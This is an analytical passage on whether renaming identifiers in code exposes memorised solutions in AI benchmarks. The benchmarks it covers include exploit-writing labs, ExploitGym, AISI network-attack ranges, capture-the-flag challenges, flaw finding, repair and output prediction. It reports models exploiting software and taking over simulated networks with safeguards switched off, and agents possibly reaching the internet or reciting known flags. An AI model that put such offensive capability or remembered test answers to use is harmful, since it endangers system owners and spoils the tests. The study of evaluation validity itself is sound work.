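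Jin and colleagues suggest that the models knew what an attack on a common flaw looks like without understanding the mechanism behind it. Locks, for example, are good practice in ordinary code, and a model that imitates good code may add them where they do harm. The researchers stress that this is untested speculation, and they also consider simpler causes, such as poor arithmetic for the wrong sizes.

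A working published solution to the race-condition lab has to repeat the attack, so a model that closely reproduced one would repeat it too. Programmers have been publishing Dirty COW exploits since 2016, yet no model wrote a working one for either version of that lab. If the explanation is right, most attempts therefore seem to have relied on general knowledge of the flaw type or an incomplete memory of the method. The three successes may be different, because an exploit without errors could be a copy.

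The error types could have helped to explain the effect of renaming, but the reported percentages combine the original and renamed versions. If models had usually repeated the attack in the original race-condition lab but rarely in the renamed one, this would suggest that the original names had triggered recall of a known method, since both versions of the code make it equally clear that the attack must be repeated. The researchers have released their raw data, so others could check whether this happened.

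### The helper model, refusals and grading

A helper model, apparently GPT-4o, took part in every attempt, so the scores partly reflect its advice. GPT-4o may have memorised material from SEED Labs and passed on parts of a solution to a model that had never seen the labs. If it recognised the original programs more easily than the renamed ones, its advice would have been worse after renaming, which could have lowered another model's score. GPT-4o's own results show no sign of this, since it made fewer errors on the renamed labs, but they come from only five attempts on each version. The helper's identity is also not entirely clear, because one sentence in the paper attributes part of the refinement to GPT-4o-mini.

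Refusals could also have affected the comparison. Llama3 cooperated in only 27% of its responses on average, and in 13% on the return-to-libc lab. The other four models averaged between 93% and 97%. Jin and colleagues break these rates down by model and lab but not by version. If meaningless names made a program look less like an attack exercise, Llama3 may have refused less often on the renamed version and had more chances to improve its code. Its change in errors would then partly reflect how often it refused. This matters less for the other models, though Dolphin-Mistral's rate fell to 75% on Dirty COW.

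A grader who compares a model's code with a single reference solution could count differences as errors even when the model's approach works. The researchers describe this comparison but do not report running the models' code. The grader also has to decide whether two related mistakes count as one error or two, which matters when a model has only six or eight errors across five labs.

Dirty COW is a poor fit for the renaming test because the flaw is in the kernel, and an exploit has to call the kernel's functions by their real names. A tester can rename only the identifiers in the small program that comes with the lab. A model that knows Dirty COW from public accounts has little need for those names. Jin and colleagues do not explain what they renamed in this lab. Without Dirty COW, the comparison would be based on four labs.

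### Exploit writing since 2024

No model solved a renamed lab, but the experiment tested only models available in 2024. Jin and colleagues planned to test models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which were released while they were still working. No results from those tests seem to have appeared by December 2026, nor has anyone else seemingly repeated the five-lab test with newer models. Progress in exploit writing since then therefore has to be judged from other tests.

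*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the SEED task. Each of its 898 tasks supplies the source code of a real program, a description of its flaw and an input that triggers it. An agent, a model connected to software that lets it run commands and see the results, has two hours to turn that input into a working exploit. The programs include the Chromium browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, both vastly larger than a SEED exercise.

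With standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 on 120, or 13%. Opus 4.6 succeeded on only 15, so the ability was not widespread even among recent models. On the 193 kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 22 times and Mythos Preview 12 times, while no other model succeeded more than once. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard protections on. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120.

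Recall is unlikely to account for most of these successes. Complete solutions to most of the tasks are not widely available, which Wang and colleagues regard as some protection against contamination, but some of the kernel tasks come from a Google programme that publishes exploits and detailed write-ups. To deal with such cases, a separate judging agent checked each apparent success for shortcuts, including copies of public exploits. In one task, GPT-5.4 exploited a browser flaw that an automated tool had reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cut-off. During the attempt, it calculated the memory addresses it needed, the kind of detail that the 2024 models usually got wrong, but it failed when the researchers switched the protections back on.

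Better models are only part of the reason for the improvement. Jin and colleagues gave their models up to 15 rounds of advice but describe no way for the models to run their code. Mythos Preview took an average of 225 steps in the ExploitGym tasks it solved, and could see the result of each command. A model can correct a wrong size much more easily after seeing the program crash. Tools alone were not enough, though, since Opus 4.6 used the same agent software as Mythos Preview and solved about a tenth as many tasks.

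Wang and colleagues' results also show that grading against a single solution can miss working exploits. Mythos Preview obtained the flag on another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on another 90, by exploiting a different flaw from the one they had received. The benchmark does not count these as successes because it measures work on a specific flaw.

GPT-4o can be compared more directly with newer models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI had also run GPT-4o on this network, but it never finished, since Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. The conditions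 were unequal, as GPT-4o could use up to 10 million tokens per attempt and Mythos Preview up to 100 million.

One month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had finished "Cooling Tower" before. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. AISI also sets shorter tasks, which include exploiting web applications and analysing compiled programs. Mythos Preview solved all six that AISI rates at eight hours or more of expert work, on every attempt. Attacking a network takes more than writing exploits, and these networks had no active defenders, but a model with these results would probably solve most of the five SEED Labs.

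In December 2026, AISI published results for a harder network, "Zero Energy", which it built with help from the security company SpecterOps. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that, unlike "The Last Ones", the network has no planted route for an attacker to find. There was therefore no intended solution for a model to remember.

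AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that an error in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still considers the result a conservative estimate of what the two models can do.

The five-lab test would probably be too easy for models like these. The 2024 models solved so few of the original labs that their success rate could fall by 12 percentage points at most. A model that solves all five labs in both versions shows no drop, whether it remembers the solutions or works them out. This ceiling effect may be one reason why renaming has made almost no difference to newer agents in capture-the-flag challenges.

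## Renaming in capture-the-flag challenges

Renaming made hardly any difference in a much larger experiment than the one on SEED Labs. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues (2026) changed the source code of 16 public CTFs in various ways and tested agents on the original and changed versions. The agents succeeded in 98.0% of attempts on the original challenges and 97.3% on the renamed ones, whereas no model in the SEED Labs experiment solved a renamed lab.

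The researchers, most of them at Imperial College London, mainly wanted to know how well agents cope with altered code. They mention contamination as a weakness of public challenges, but they did not design the experiment to measure recall.

### Twenty-four versions of each challenge

The tool Evolve-CTF takes a challenge written in Python and produces a family of 24 versions, including the original. All of them have the same weakness, so the same strategy solves every one. The tool confirms this by checking each version against the challenge's reference solution.

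The tool renames a program's identifiers using either combinations of common programming words or random strings in several alphabets. For example, the Cybench challenge Dynastic comes with a short program that encrypts a message by shifting each letter according to its position. In the renamed version, the function `encrypt` becomes `queue_de` and `to_identity_map` becomes `filter_l`. These names are uninformative and slightly misleading, since the program contains no queue or filter.

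Evolve-CTF can also insert four kinds of material that have no effect on the result:

- nested loops that never run
- conditional statements that never apply, or error handling around existing code
- functions that the program does not need
- comments, some in random characters and some describing things the program does not do

A fifth option combines all four, using fewer insertions of each kind so that the program is not much longer than with one kind alone. Finally, the tool can pass the program through PyObfuscator, an existing program that makes Python code hard to read by replacing all names, encrypting the text strings and compressing the code.

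Starting from the original program, the tool renames the identifiers or leaves them alone, then makes one of the five insertions or none, and then obfuscates the result or does not. This tree of choices gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions.

Two of the 16 challenges come from Cybench and 14 from InterCode, a set based on the student competition picoCTF. Three require the agent to decrypt something, and ten require it to understand or modify a program. The other three only require it to run a program and perhaps enter a password or interpret the output.

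Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models released between June and December 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. They retested four with a high reasoning setting, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, for a total of 1,040 attempts per version and 24,960 overall. An agent could run shell commands and Python code, submit up to three flags, and use up to 200,000 tokens per attempt.

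### The scores

| Version | Success rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 96.7–99.3% |
| Renamed | 97.3% | 95.8–98.9% |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% | 95.1–98.9% |
| Loops inserted | 88.5% | about 85–92% |
| Renamed, loops inserted | 81.2% | about 77–85% |
| Combined insertions | 64.0% | about 59–69% |
| Renamed, combined insertions | 55.7% | about 51–61% |
| Obfuscator alone | 28.4% | about 24–33% |

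Honarvar and colleagues report the first three intervals. These are about twice as wide as they would be if all 1,040 attempts were independent, presumably because a model that solves a challenge once usually solves it again. The intervals marked "about" are estimates for the other scores, made by doubling the width that independent attempts would give.

The high reasoning setting had little effect. It somewhat helped GPT-5.1 and slightly hurt Gemini 3 Pro.

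### What a drop of 0.7 points supports

The scores correspond to about 21 failures in 1,040 attempts on the original version and about 28 in 1,040 on the renamed version. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the drop in score would be roughly −0.6 to 2.0 percentage points.

The attempts are not independent, because runs were repeated, four of the nine models count twice, and five of the InterCode challenges have the same solution, which is to get past a password check written into the program. But the same models attempted the same challenges in both versions, which removes some of the noise from the comparison. Doubling the width of the interval, which is probably cautious, gives a range from −1.9 to 3.3 points. Renaming alone therefore seems to have lowered these agents' scores on these challenges by at most three or four points.

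The small drop in score does not show that the models recalled few solutions. The recall formula divides the 0.7-point drop by the 2.7% failure rate on the renamed version, which gives 26%. This estimate is unstable because there were so few failures. A drop of 2.0 points from the same original score would give 50%, and no drop would give zero.

Suppose the agents could solve 97.3% of the challenges without memory, as the formula assumes. If they also recalled the solution to every original challenge, they would score 100% on the originals, so renaming could lower their score by at most 2.7 points by removing recall. The narrower of the two intervals is almost that wide. The experiment therefore could not reliably distinguish agents that recalled everything from agents that recalled nothing, even if renaming removed all recall and did not lower scores in any other way.

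### Challenges that agents could already solve

This ceiling effect arises because Honarvar and colleagues ran preliminary tests and kept challenges that models could already solve. This was sensible for their purpose, because a change to the code can only lower a score that starts above zero. In a test of recall, however, this selection removes most of the challenges on which memory could have affected the result.

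Three of the 16 challenges only require running a supplied program, which works whatever names the code uses. Their instructions suggest or state that the agent should run it. Nearly all the models solved every version of these challenges, including the obfuscated ones, often without trying to undo the obfuscation. Honarvar and colleagues recommend leaving such challenges out of future evaluations. Including them reduces any effect that renaming has on the average.

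Several of the other challenges need only a small edit. In one, the agent has to disable a line that ends the program too early, and in another it has to print hidden code instead of running it. A published write-up would save a competent programmer a minute or two on either, so an agent that remembered it would have little advantage.

Other InterCode challenges would not leave much more room for scores to rise. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, the documentation for a public version of the set, reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.6% of 78 challenges, all but five, and GPT-5.1 solved 89.7%, all but eight. In an earlier test, Gemini Ultra 1.0 solved about 30% of a slightly different selection. A renaming test on InterCode could have revealed much more about that model than about those released since.

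### Tools as a substitute for names

A reader can guess what a function does from a name such as `encrypt`. An agent that can run code can find out more reliably by calling the function and looking at the result. It can also test a guess about one line, print a value halfway through the program, or change the program and run it again. Good names save the agent some of this work but aren't essential.

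The tool counts fit this explanation. Across all attempts, the agents used tools 4,440 times on the original challenges and 4,535 times on the renamed ones, an increase of about 2%, or one extra use in every 11 attempts. Python was the most common tool in both cases, followed by a command for displaying files. Agents confused by the new names would probably have needed many more steps.

Tool use rose much more with the combined insertions, to 8,776. The agents used `grep`, which searches for text in files, 1,786 times. On the original challenges, it was not among the ten most-used tools, the last of which had 26 uses. Use of `sed`, which can print selected lines of a file, rose from 124 to 943. The agents had evidently stopped reading whole files and were searching for the relevant parts.

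Renamed programs still contain many names that an agent can search for. In one attempt, DeepSeek V3.2 worked on a version of Cybench's Primary Knowledge challenge with renamed identifiers and combined insertions. The agent found a line that imported `FLAG` from another file. It then searched for standard functions that convert text to numbers, which led it to the encryption step. Renaming has to leave names defined elsewhere unchanged, and these were the most useful names in the program, so this challenge was not a severe test of working without names.

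It is unclear how much of the agents' success on renamed challenges was due to tools. The models in the SEED Labs experiment could not run their code, but they were also older and had harder tasks. Honarvar and colleagues did not run the same models on the same challenges without tools, which would have separated these causes. In some of the logs, recent models also seem to handle meaningless names just by reading the code. After decompressing an obfuscated program, DeepSeek V3.2 inferred that `fPVpWan3mg2b` stood for `int`, Python's function for converting a value to a whole number, and carried on.

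### What stayed the same in every version

Evolve-CTF changes only source code. The flag seems to have been the same in all 24 versions of a challenge, since the changes preserve what the program does and the original reference solution still has to work. The task text apparently stayed the same too, because Honarvar and colleagues note that its advice to run a file remained valid after every change. They do not describe changing the names of challenges or files, and in the logs the main file of Primary Knowledge is still called `source.py` after renaming and after obfuscation.

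That file name is too common to identify a challenge, but others are more distinctive. An example task from Inspect Evals names the file `unpackme.flag.py` and states that the flag begins with "picoCTF". A model that had read a write-up of this challenge might recognise it before opening the file. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), which applies renaming to a well-known test of software repair, avoids the file-name clue because it also replaces file paths and module names.

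A remembered flag would count as a success in either version. Honarvar and colleagues ran their tests with Inspect, a testing framework from UK AISI. According to UK AISI's documentation for an InterCode test, an answer passes if it contains the correct flag. Renaming cannot detect this form of recall if the model recognises the challenge from its task text. Some test developers try to prevent such recall by keeping the flags out of web crawls. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, which documents another set of challenges, says that its published files contain placeholders instead of the real flags for this reason.

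The obfuscated versions provide a rough check on whether the agents were reciting flags. Obfuscation hides the code but leaves the flag, and apparently the task text and file name, unchanged, so a model that could recall the flag from the task text or file name could submit it without reading the program. On the lowest-scoring obfuscated version, the agents succeeded 22.9% of the time, and almost 19 points of that came from the three challenges that only require running the program. They therefore succeeded about 5% of the time on the other 13 challenges. Unless they knew flags and chose not to submit them, they can rarely have recalled one from the task text or file name alone.

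This check does not detect a flag that the model recalls only when it sees familiar code, because obfuscation hides the code too. It is also a weak test for remembered methods, which an agent can apply only once it can read the program.

The agents may also have been able to look up solutions. During one attempt on Primary Knowledge, DeepSeek V3.2 installed an extra Python package, which suggests that it had some internet access. Inspect Evals' *Cybench* warns that the set's default test environment has unrestricted network access. Programs for downloading web pages are not among the experiment's ten most-used tools, but an agent can also download a page with Python, and it needs to do so only once per challenge. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) argues that execution traces, unlike overall scores, can establish which successes an agent earned.

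### Versions below the ceiling

Renaming had a larger effect on versions that were already harder. It lowered the success rate from 88.5% to 81.2% (7.3 points) on versions with inserted loops, and from 64.0% to 55.7% (8.3 points) on versions with the combined insertions.

These drops are less likely to be chance. If the attempts were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 4 to 10 points for the loops and 4 to 13 for the combination. Doubling their width gives 1 to 13 and 0 to 17. The obfuscated versions again help to judge the noise, because PyObfuscator replaces all names and renaming a program beforehand should make almost no difference. Both drops are larger than the 5.9-point spread among the 12 obfuscated versions, which all scored between 22.9% and 28.8% even though they also differ in their insertions.

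Honarvar and colleagues conclude that models are highly robust to disrupted names. Their figures support this for short, uncluttered programs, but renaming increased the number of failures by about 63% in programs with loops and about 23% in programs with combined insertions.

One possible reason is that the model can no longer recall the challenge. The insertions break up the challenge's familiar text, so the original names may be the clearest remaining sign of where it came from, and removing them too could stop the model from recognising it. When only the names change, the model can still recognise the challenge from its structure, which would explain why renaming alone had so little effect. Recall also has more room to raise the score on harder versions.

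Another possibility is that renaming made the programs harder to read. The original names help an agent distinguish real code from filler. Evolve-CTF builds the filler's names from the same kinds of programming words and random strings that it uses for renaming. A function called `encrypt` stands out among such names until it is renamed to something like `queue_de`. Renaming therefore disguises the real code only when there is filler around it. This explanation also fits the result for inserted comments, which are easy to skip and don't compete with the names of real functions. Renaming lowered the score there by only 0.9 points, although the score for that version was close to the ceiling.

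The extra tokens in random names also add up when an agent displays or searches a long file several times. Under a limit of 200,000 tokens, the renamed version could then score lower even if the agent understood it equally well.

On versions with inserted loops, the average number of tool calls rose after renaming, from 5.0 to 5.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 6.0 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.5. This increase fits both explanations, since an agent that no longer remembers a solution also has to do more work.

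Reading effort is probably the more important cause. Most of the solutions are simple, and the cluttered versions are difficult because the relevant lines are hard to find. Remembering that the solution is to remove a password check doesn't help much in finding them. Names may also not have been the only difference, since Evolve-CTF chooses its insertions at random and may have inserted different loops in the renamed programs than in the others. Averaging over 16 challenges should even out some of this variation, but perhaps not all.

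Honarvar and colleagues found that 97.9% of all failures came from reaching the token limit, 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags, and 1% from a 50-message limit that applied to InterCode. They take this as evidence that the changes made the agents work harder but did not usually lead them to wrong answers. This may be right, but the success rates imply that more than four fifths of the failures occurred on obfuscated versions. About 200 failures had causes other than the token limit, enough to include every failure on the original and renamed versions. The overall figure is therefore weak evidence about why renaming by itself sometimes led to failure.

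### Obfuscation as a separate skill

Obfuscation had by far the largest effect. With the obfuscator alone, the success rate fell to 28.4%. Excluding the three challenges that only need to be run, it was about 12%. If a tester treated obfuscation as a stronger form of renaming and applied the recall formula, the result would be 97%, meaning that the agents had remembered nearly every solution. That is very hard to believe, because most of the challenges need only a small edit.

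The formula fails here because obfuscation makes an agent much less likely to succeed without recall. An obfuscated file contains a block of compressed data. The agent has to recognise the compression, write a short script to reverse it, and then make sense of code with meaningless names and encrypted text. The original challenge requires none of these extra steps, and even an agent that has never seen the challenge has to complete them.

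Two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 on the obfuscated version of Primary Knowledge show how much can depend on decompressing the program. The challenge uses RSA, an encryption method whose security relies on a large number being the product of two primes. Here the number is prime, which makes the message easy to decrypt. In one attempt, the agent decompressed the program, spent some time decoding its names and numbers, and found the flag from the challenge's output file, which was not obfuscated. In the other, its first decompression command had a typo, so it tried to run the program instead and used many tokens trying to install a missing package. By the time it had decompressed the code and discovered that the number was not a product of two primes, it had reached the token limit. Honarvar and colleagues think it would probably have succeeded with more tokens.

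The model presumably had the same memories in both attempts, and it identified the encryption method in both. The outcome depended on a small error in a task unrelated to the challenge. In this case, a larger token limit would probably have changed the result more than any difference in what the model remembered.

Other researchers measure the ability to undo obfuscation itself. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) tests it on JavaScript, including malicious programs, and reports separate results for different techniques. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) studies code reconstructed from compiled programs. In one of its comparisons, the model Qwen2.5-Coder raised a measure of lexical consistency from 33.2% to 49.4% on code with false branches, a technique similar to Evolve-CTF's inserted conditionals. On code with substituted instructions, the same measure fell from 87.0% to 85.3%, which suggests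 that success with one form of obfuscation does not guarantee success with another.

*More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) divides restoring names into two skills, detecting obscured names and suggesting meaningful replacements, and finds that a model can be good at one without being good at the other. Changing a program's control flow, the order in which its parts run, made the results worse. A tester who combines renaming with such changes will probably see a larger drop in score, but it will be harder to attribute any of that drop to memory.

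## Renaming in other code tasks: finding flaws, repairing them and predicting output

The experiments on exploit writing and capture-the-flag challenges could not separate the effect of disrupting a model's memory from that of making the code harder to read. Researchers have also renamed identifiers in tests of finding flaws, repairing them and predicting a program's output. Some of these tests use newly written programs, so a model has no published solution to remember, and one checks directly for remembered answers.

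### Random names and false names

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports an early result on finding flaws. In their test, SecLLMHolmes, the researchers ask a model whether a piece of code contains a particular type of flaw. The test has 228 pieces of code: 48 that the researchers wrote (half flawed and half repaired), 30 from real projects, and 150 altered versions of the handwritten ones. They ran it on eight models available in 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

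They report that changing function or variable names, or adding library functions, led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. Neither figure seems to measure renaming alone. GPT-4's 17% matches its average across six kinds of change with one of the three prompts. Three of the six replace names, for example by calling a safe function `vulnerable` or an unsafe one `non_vulnerable`. The other three involve library functions, such as a dangerous function that the program uses safely. With that prompt, GPT-4 switched from a right answer to a wrong one ten times, only three of them after a name change. The same calculation gives 29% and 19% for the two versions of PaLM 2, so it is unclear how the 26% was calculated.

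Ullah and colleagues also tried random names, which are closer to what a recall test would use. Their main results cover five models with three prompts each. Renaming functions or parameters at random turned 15 of 360 answers from right to wrong. Adding spaces or line breaks did the same to 16 of 360, so these models were apparently no more sensitive to random names than to extra whitespace.

False names did much more damage than random ones. Calling an unsafe function `non_vulnerable` turned 65 of 180 answers (36%) from right to wrong, compared with 4% for random names. With some prompts, PaLM 2 and Code Llama changed their answer on nine of 12 programs when given false names. The random names were tested on only two types of flaw and the false names on a wider range, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

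The models probably didn't make these errors because renaming stopped them from recalling memorised answers. The researchers had written the programs themselves, although some may resemble published teaching examples, and a yes-or-no answer leaves little to memorise. Instead, the names seem to have misled the models. Some of the errors are also noise. GPT-4 sometimes changed its answer when the code had not changed, and on one flawed program it was right in only four of ten identical attempts, even with randomness set to the minimum. The published counts include answers that changed from right to wrong but not from wrong to right, so this noise can only make the models look worse.

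### A large drop with a recent agent

In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder version of the task, using CyberGym, a set of known flaws in real software. The agent receives a project's source code and must produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one.

Renaming identifiers cut the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, from 63.3% to 23.3%. Replacing loops with recursion cut it nearly as much, to 31.6%. The other simple edits had much smaller effects. The agent scored 58.3% without comments, 53.3% with inserted code that never runs, and 66.7% after reformatting. The percentages fit a set of about 20 tasks with three attempts at each. Even with so few tasks, chance alone would rarely produce a 40-point drop.

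The recall formula implies from these scores that the agent remembered a solution in an estimated 52% of its attempts. Zhu and colleagues give a different explanation. They describe the new names as confusing, and found that an agent can largely undo the effect by giving the code meaningful names before looking for the flaw.

They tested this by letting the agent rewrite the edited code in a separate stage. When they told it which edit they had made, its success rate on the artificial edits rose by an average of 25.9 points. The agent could not see the original names, so it had to infer suitable ones from the code. If its earlier successes had come from remembering solutions tied to the original names, invented names should not have restored them, unless they happened to be close to the originals. The rewriting stage also had its own budget, larger than the one for the analysis, so extra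 effort may explain some of the recovery.

Changes to a program's structure also lowered the score. Zhu and colleagues collected 21 kinds of edit that developers commonly make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and left out edits that only change names. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 36.8% of attempts on average under these edits. Its success rate rose by only 3.5 percentage points when they told it which edit they had made and let it rewrite the code.

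In a related comparison, the agent found a flaw in one version of Mongoose, a networking library, but missed it in an adjacent version. The only difference was that the developers had moved part of the code into a helper function in another file. Both versions are public, so there is no obvious reason for the model to remember one better than the other. But the agent fails more than a third of the time on unchanged code, so one success and one failure could be luck.

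### Choosing only earlier successes

*SeCuRepair* (2025), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, found a similarly large effect in a much smaller test of flaw repair. The researchers took ten flawed functions that existing repair models had fixed correctly, gave the local variables natural alternative names, such as `size` for `len`, and asked the models to repair the functions again. One of the researchers judged the new repairs, and the three models, VulMaster, FAVOR and CodeT5, failed in 40% to 70% of cases.

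In one case, VulMaster correctly added a check on the value of a variable called `plenbytes`. After the researchers renamed the variable to `nbytes`, the model added an irrelevant function call and left the flaw in place. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to associate the fix with the variable's name, not the rule behind the fix.

The result is weaker than it looks because the sample included only repairs that had already succeeded, so renaming could lower the success rate but not raise it. In an invented example, a model repairs 20 of 100 flaws under the original names. After renaming, it fails on eight of those 20 but repairs eight of the other 80. Its overall success rate is still 20%, but a tester who looks only at the original 20 sees 40% of the repairs fail.

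If a is the share of original successes that fail after renaming, and b is the share of original failures that succeed after renaming, the score drop is:

S_original − S_renamed = a × S_original − b × (1 − S_original)

The ten-case test measured a but gave no information about b. In the invented example, a is 0.4, b is 0.1, and the drop is zero.

Zhu and colleagues chose CyberGym tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved, then retested it on the unchanged code. It succeeded only 63.3% of the time, partly because the limits and reasoning settings were different. Comparing its score on the renamed code with the earlier successes would have been misleading, because the drop would have been almost 77 percentage points instead of 40.

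Testing the original code again removes the luck of individual attempts, but some tasks can still be in the sample because their code happened to be written in a way that suited this model. Almost any edit would tend to make those tasks harder. On four tasks, Zhu and colleagues made four of the developers' edits and their reverses, and the agent did worse in all eight cases than on the original code. They conclude that making an edit matters more than its direction, but this kind of selection would produce the same pattern. Selection probably explains little of the 40-point drop, though, since reformatting the code did not lower the score.

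Running the repair models again on the original functions would have been a less useful control. Yang and colleagues apparently set them to produce the same answer every time, so the original repairs would have succeeded again. An irrelevant edit, such as adding a few blank lines, would have been a better control. If that had also broken several of the ten repairs, the new names would not have been the important part of the change.

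Memorisation is still a more plausible cause here than in the other tests on flaws. The new names were as readable as the old ones, and the models had trained on other functions from the same projects. When the researchers retrained them without this overlap, the share of fixes identical to the developers' fell by 88% to 90%. Some of the ten original repairs may therefore have reproduced memorised project code.

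The same paper includes a larger test without the selection problem. The researchers replaced one local variable in each function with a random string and used CodeBLEU, a similarity score, to measure how closely the models' repairs resembled the developers' fixes. VulMaster's score fell by 14.75% and their own model's by 3.39%. These have to be relative changes, because VulMaster's original score was only 11.62. The drops are much closer in points, at about 1.7 and 1.1. Part of both drops could also be an artefact, because if the developers' fixes kept the old name, a repair with the new name would resemble them less even if it worked equally well.

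### Repair tests that include the failures

In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) ran the program's tests on each repair, which avoids the problem with similarity scores. They did not restrict the sample to earlier successes. They used short Java programs with deliberately inserted bugs, most unrelated to security, and five small models that other researchers had trained for repair. Each model made ten attempts at each bug and got credit if any attempt passed the tests. Rabbi and Yang changed only one name per program, choosing a natural alternative such as `count` for `temp`.

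They report that renaming a local variable reduced success by 50% to 57%, but their percentages seem to contain a mistake. Another of their comparisons covers only seven bugs, yet it lists success rates of 12.5%, 22.22% and 30%, none of which is possible. The figures would fit if the researchers divided the number of bugs fixed by the total number of bugs plus the number fixed. The table shows the results recalculated on that assumption, with all five models combined.

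| Renamed identifier | Bugs × models | Fixed before renaming | Fixed after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One local variable | 500 | 133 (27%) | 54 (11%) |
| One method (a function inside a class) | 745 | 224 (30%) | 208 (28%) |
| One parameter (a function's input) | about 810 | 228 (28%) | 226 (28%) |

On these figures, renaming a local variable removed about 59% of the successful repairs, slightly more than the paper reports. The other two changes made little difference.

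Memorisation does not explain this pattern very well. The models may have seen correct solutions, because the bugs were inserted into Java versions of HumanEval's public programming tasks. But changing a method's name barely affected the results, even though the name usually describes the task and so ought to be the strongest reminder of a known solution. Renaming a temporary variable should matter less. Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models had learned to rely on familiar patterns of names when locating and fixing a bug. This doesn't explain why renaming parameters had such a different effect from renaming local variables, and the researchers offer no firm explanation for the difference.

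The result also weakens the case for natural synonyms as the safest choice in a recall test. Synonyms keep code readable for people, but the models lost more than half of their repairs when a single variable changed from one ordinary name to another. The five models tested are small and belong to the PLBART and CodeT5 families, which date from 2021. Larger models may be less affected.

### Predicting output under four naming schemes

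Renaming identifiers does not change a program's output, so a model that works through the code step by step should give the same answer before and after renaming. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Names Disappear* by giving four models Python code and a call to it, and asking them to state the result without using tools.

The programs came from two public sets. ClassEval contains code with descriptive names, typically about eight characters long. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-competition problems, where names are typically about two characters long and say little. The researchers kept only programs with many branches and loops, which left 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and gave each model five attempts at each program. They used placeholder names, look-alike strings, terms from another field and misleading names. Averaged over the four models,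 the success rates were:

| Names in the program | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholder names | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Look-alike strings | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from another field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading names | 81.1% | 87.2% |

The effect varied a good deal between models. With placeholder names, GPT-4o fell from 76.6% to 70.2% on ClassEval, while Llama 4 Maverick rose from 81.1% to 83.4%. With only 37 programs, 6.4 points is about two and a half programs, so differences of this size may not mean much.

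DeepSeek V3 scored 90.0% on the original ClassEval programs, 85.5% with placeholder names and 69.3% with look-alike strings. Both renaming schemes remove every meaningful name and keep the program's structure, so they should disrupt memory to a similar degree. The further 16-point drop with look-alike strings probably comes from the difficulty of tracking names that differ by one or two similar characters. A tester who had used only look-alike strings could easily have mistaken that drop for evidence of recall.

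GPT-4o was an exception on ClassEval, where it did better with look-alike strings (74.7%) than with placeholder names. On LiveCodeBench, look-alike strings produced the lowest score for all four models. The original names in LiveCodeBench are short and uninformative, so renaming them removed little meaning. The main remaining explanations for the drops are that renaming made it harder for the models to recall memorised code and to keep track of the names.

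Misleading names lowered the LiveCodeBench average by only about three points, less than any other renaming scheme. In SecLLMHolmes, misleading names were far more harmful than random ones. This may be because a model can predict output by following values from line to line without working out what a function is for, but it has to work out what the code does to judge whether it is safe.

Le and colleagues found direct evidence that names matter more when a task is about the code's purpose. They had the same models summarise code and used GPT-4o to grade the summaries. After renaming, the score for GPT-4o's own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 on ClassEval programs, but only from 73.4 to 70.1 on LiveCodeBench programs. In one example, GPT-4o's summary identified a program as the game Minesweeper when it had its original names. After renaming, the summary described the changes to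 a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

### Old answers to new inputs

The researchers suspected that familiar names were also prompting the models to repeat outputs from their training data. They tested this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote new inputs for the programs, chosen so that the correct output would differ from the one in the original dataset.
2. The researchers removed programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a wrong guess could easily match the old answer.
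3. The models predicted the outputs for the new inputs, with the original names, look-alike strings or misleading names in the code.
4. The researchers counted how many predictions matched the old output instead of the new one.

A match is a wrong answer that suggests memorisation, because the old output no longer appears in the task and does not follow from the new input. On LiveCodeBench, one model, apparently GPT-4o, gave 13 old outputs with the original names, five with look-alike strings and two with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick gave nine, five and three. DeepSeek V3 gave none with any of the names. On ClassEval, no model gave more than two old outputs with the original names, and none gave any after renaming.

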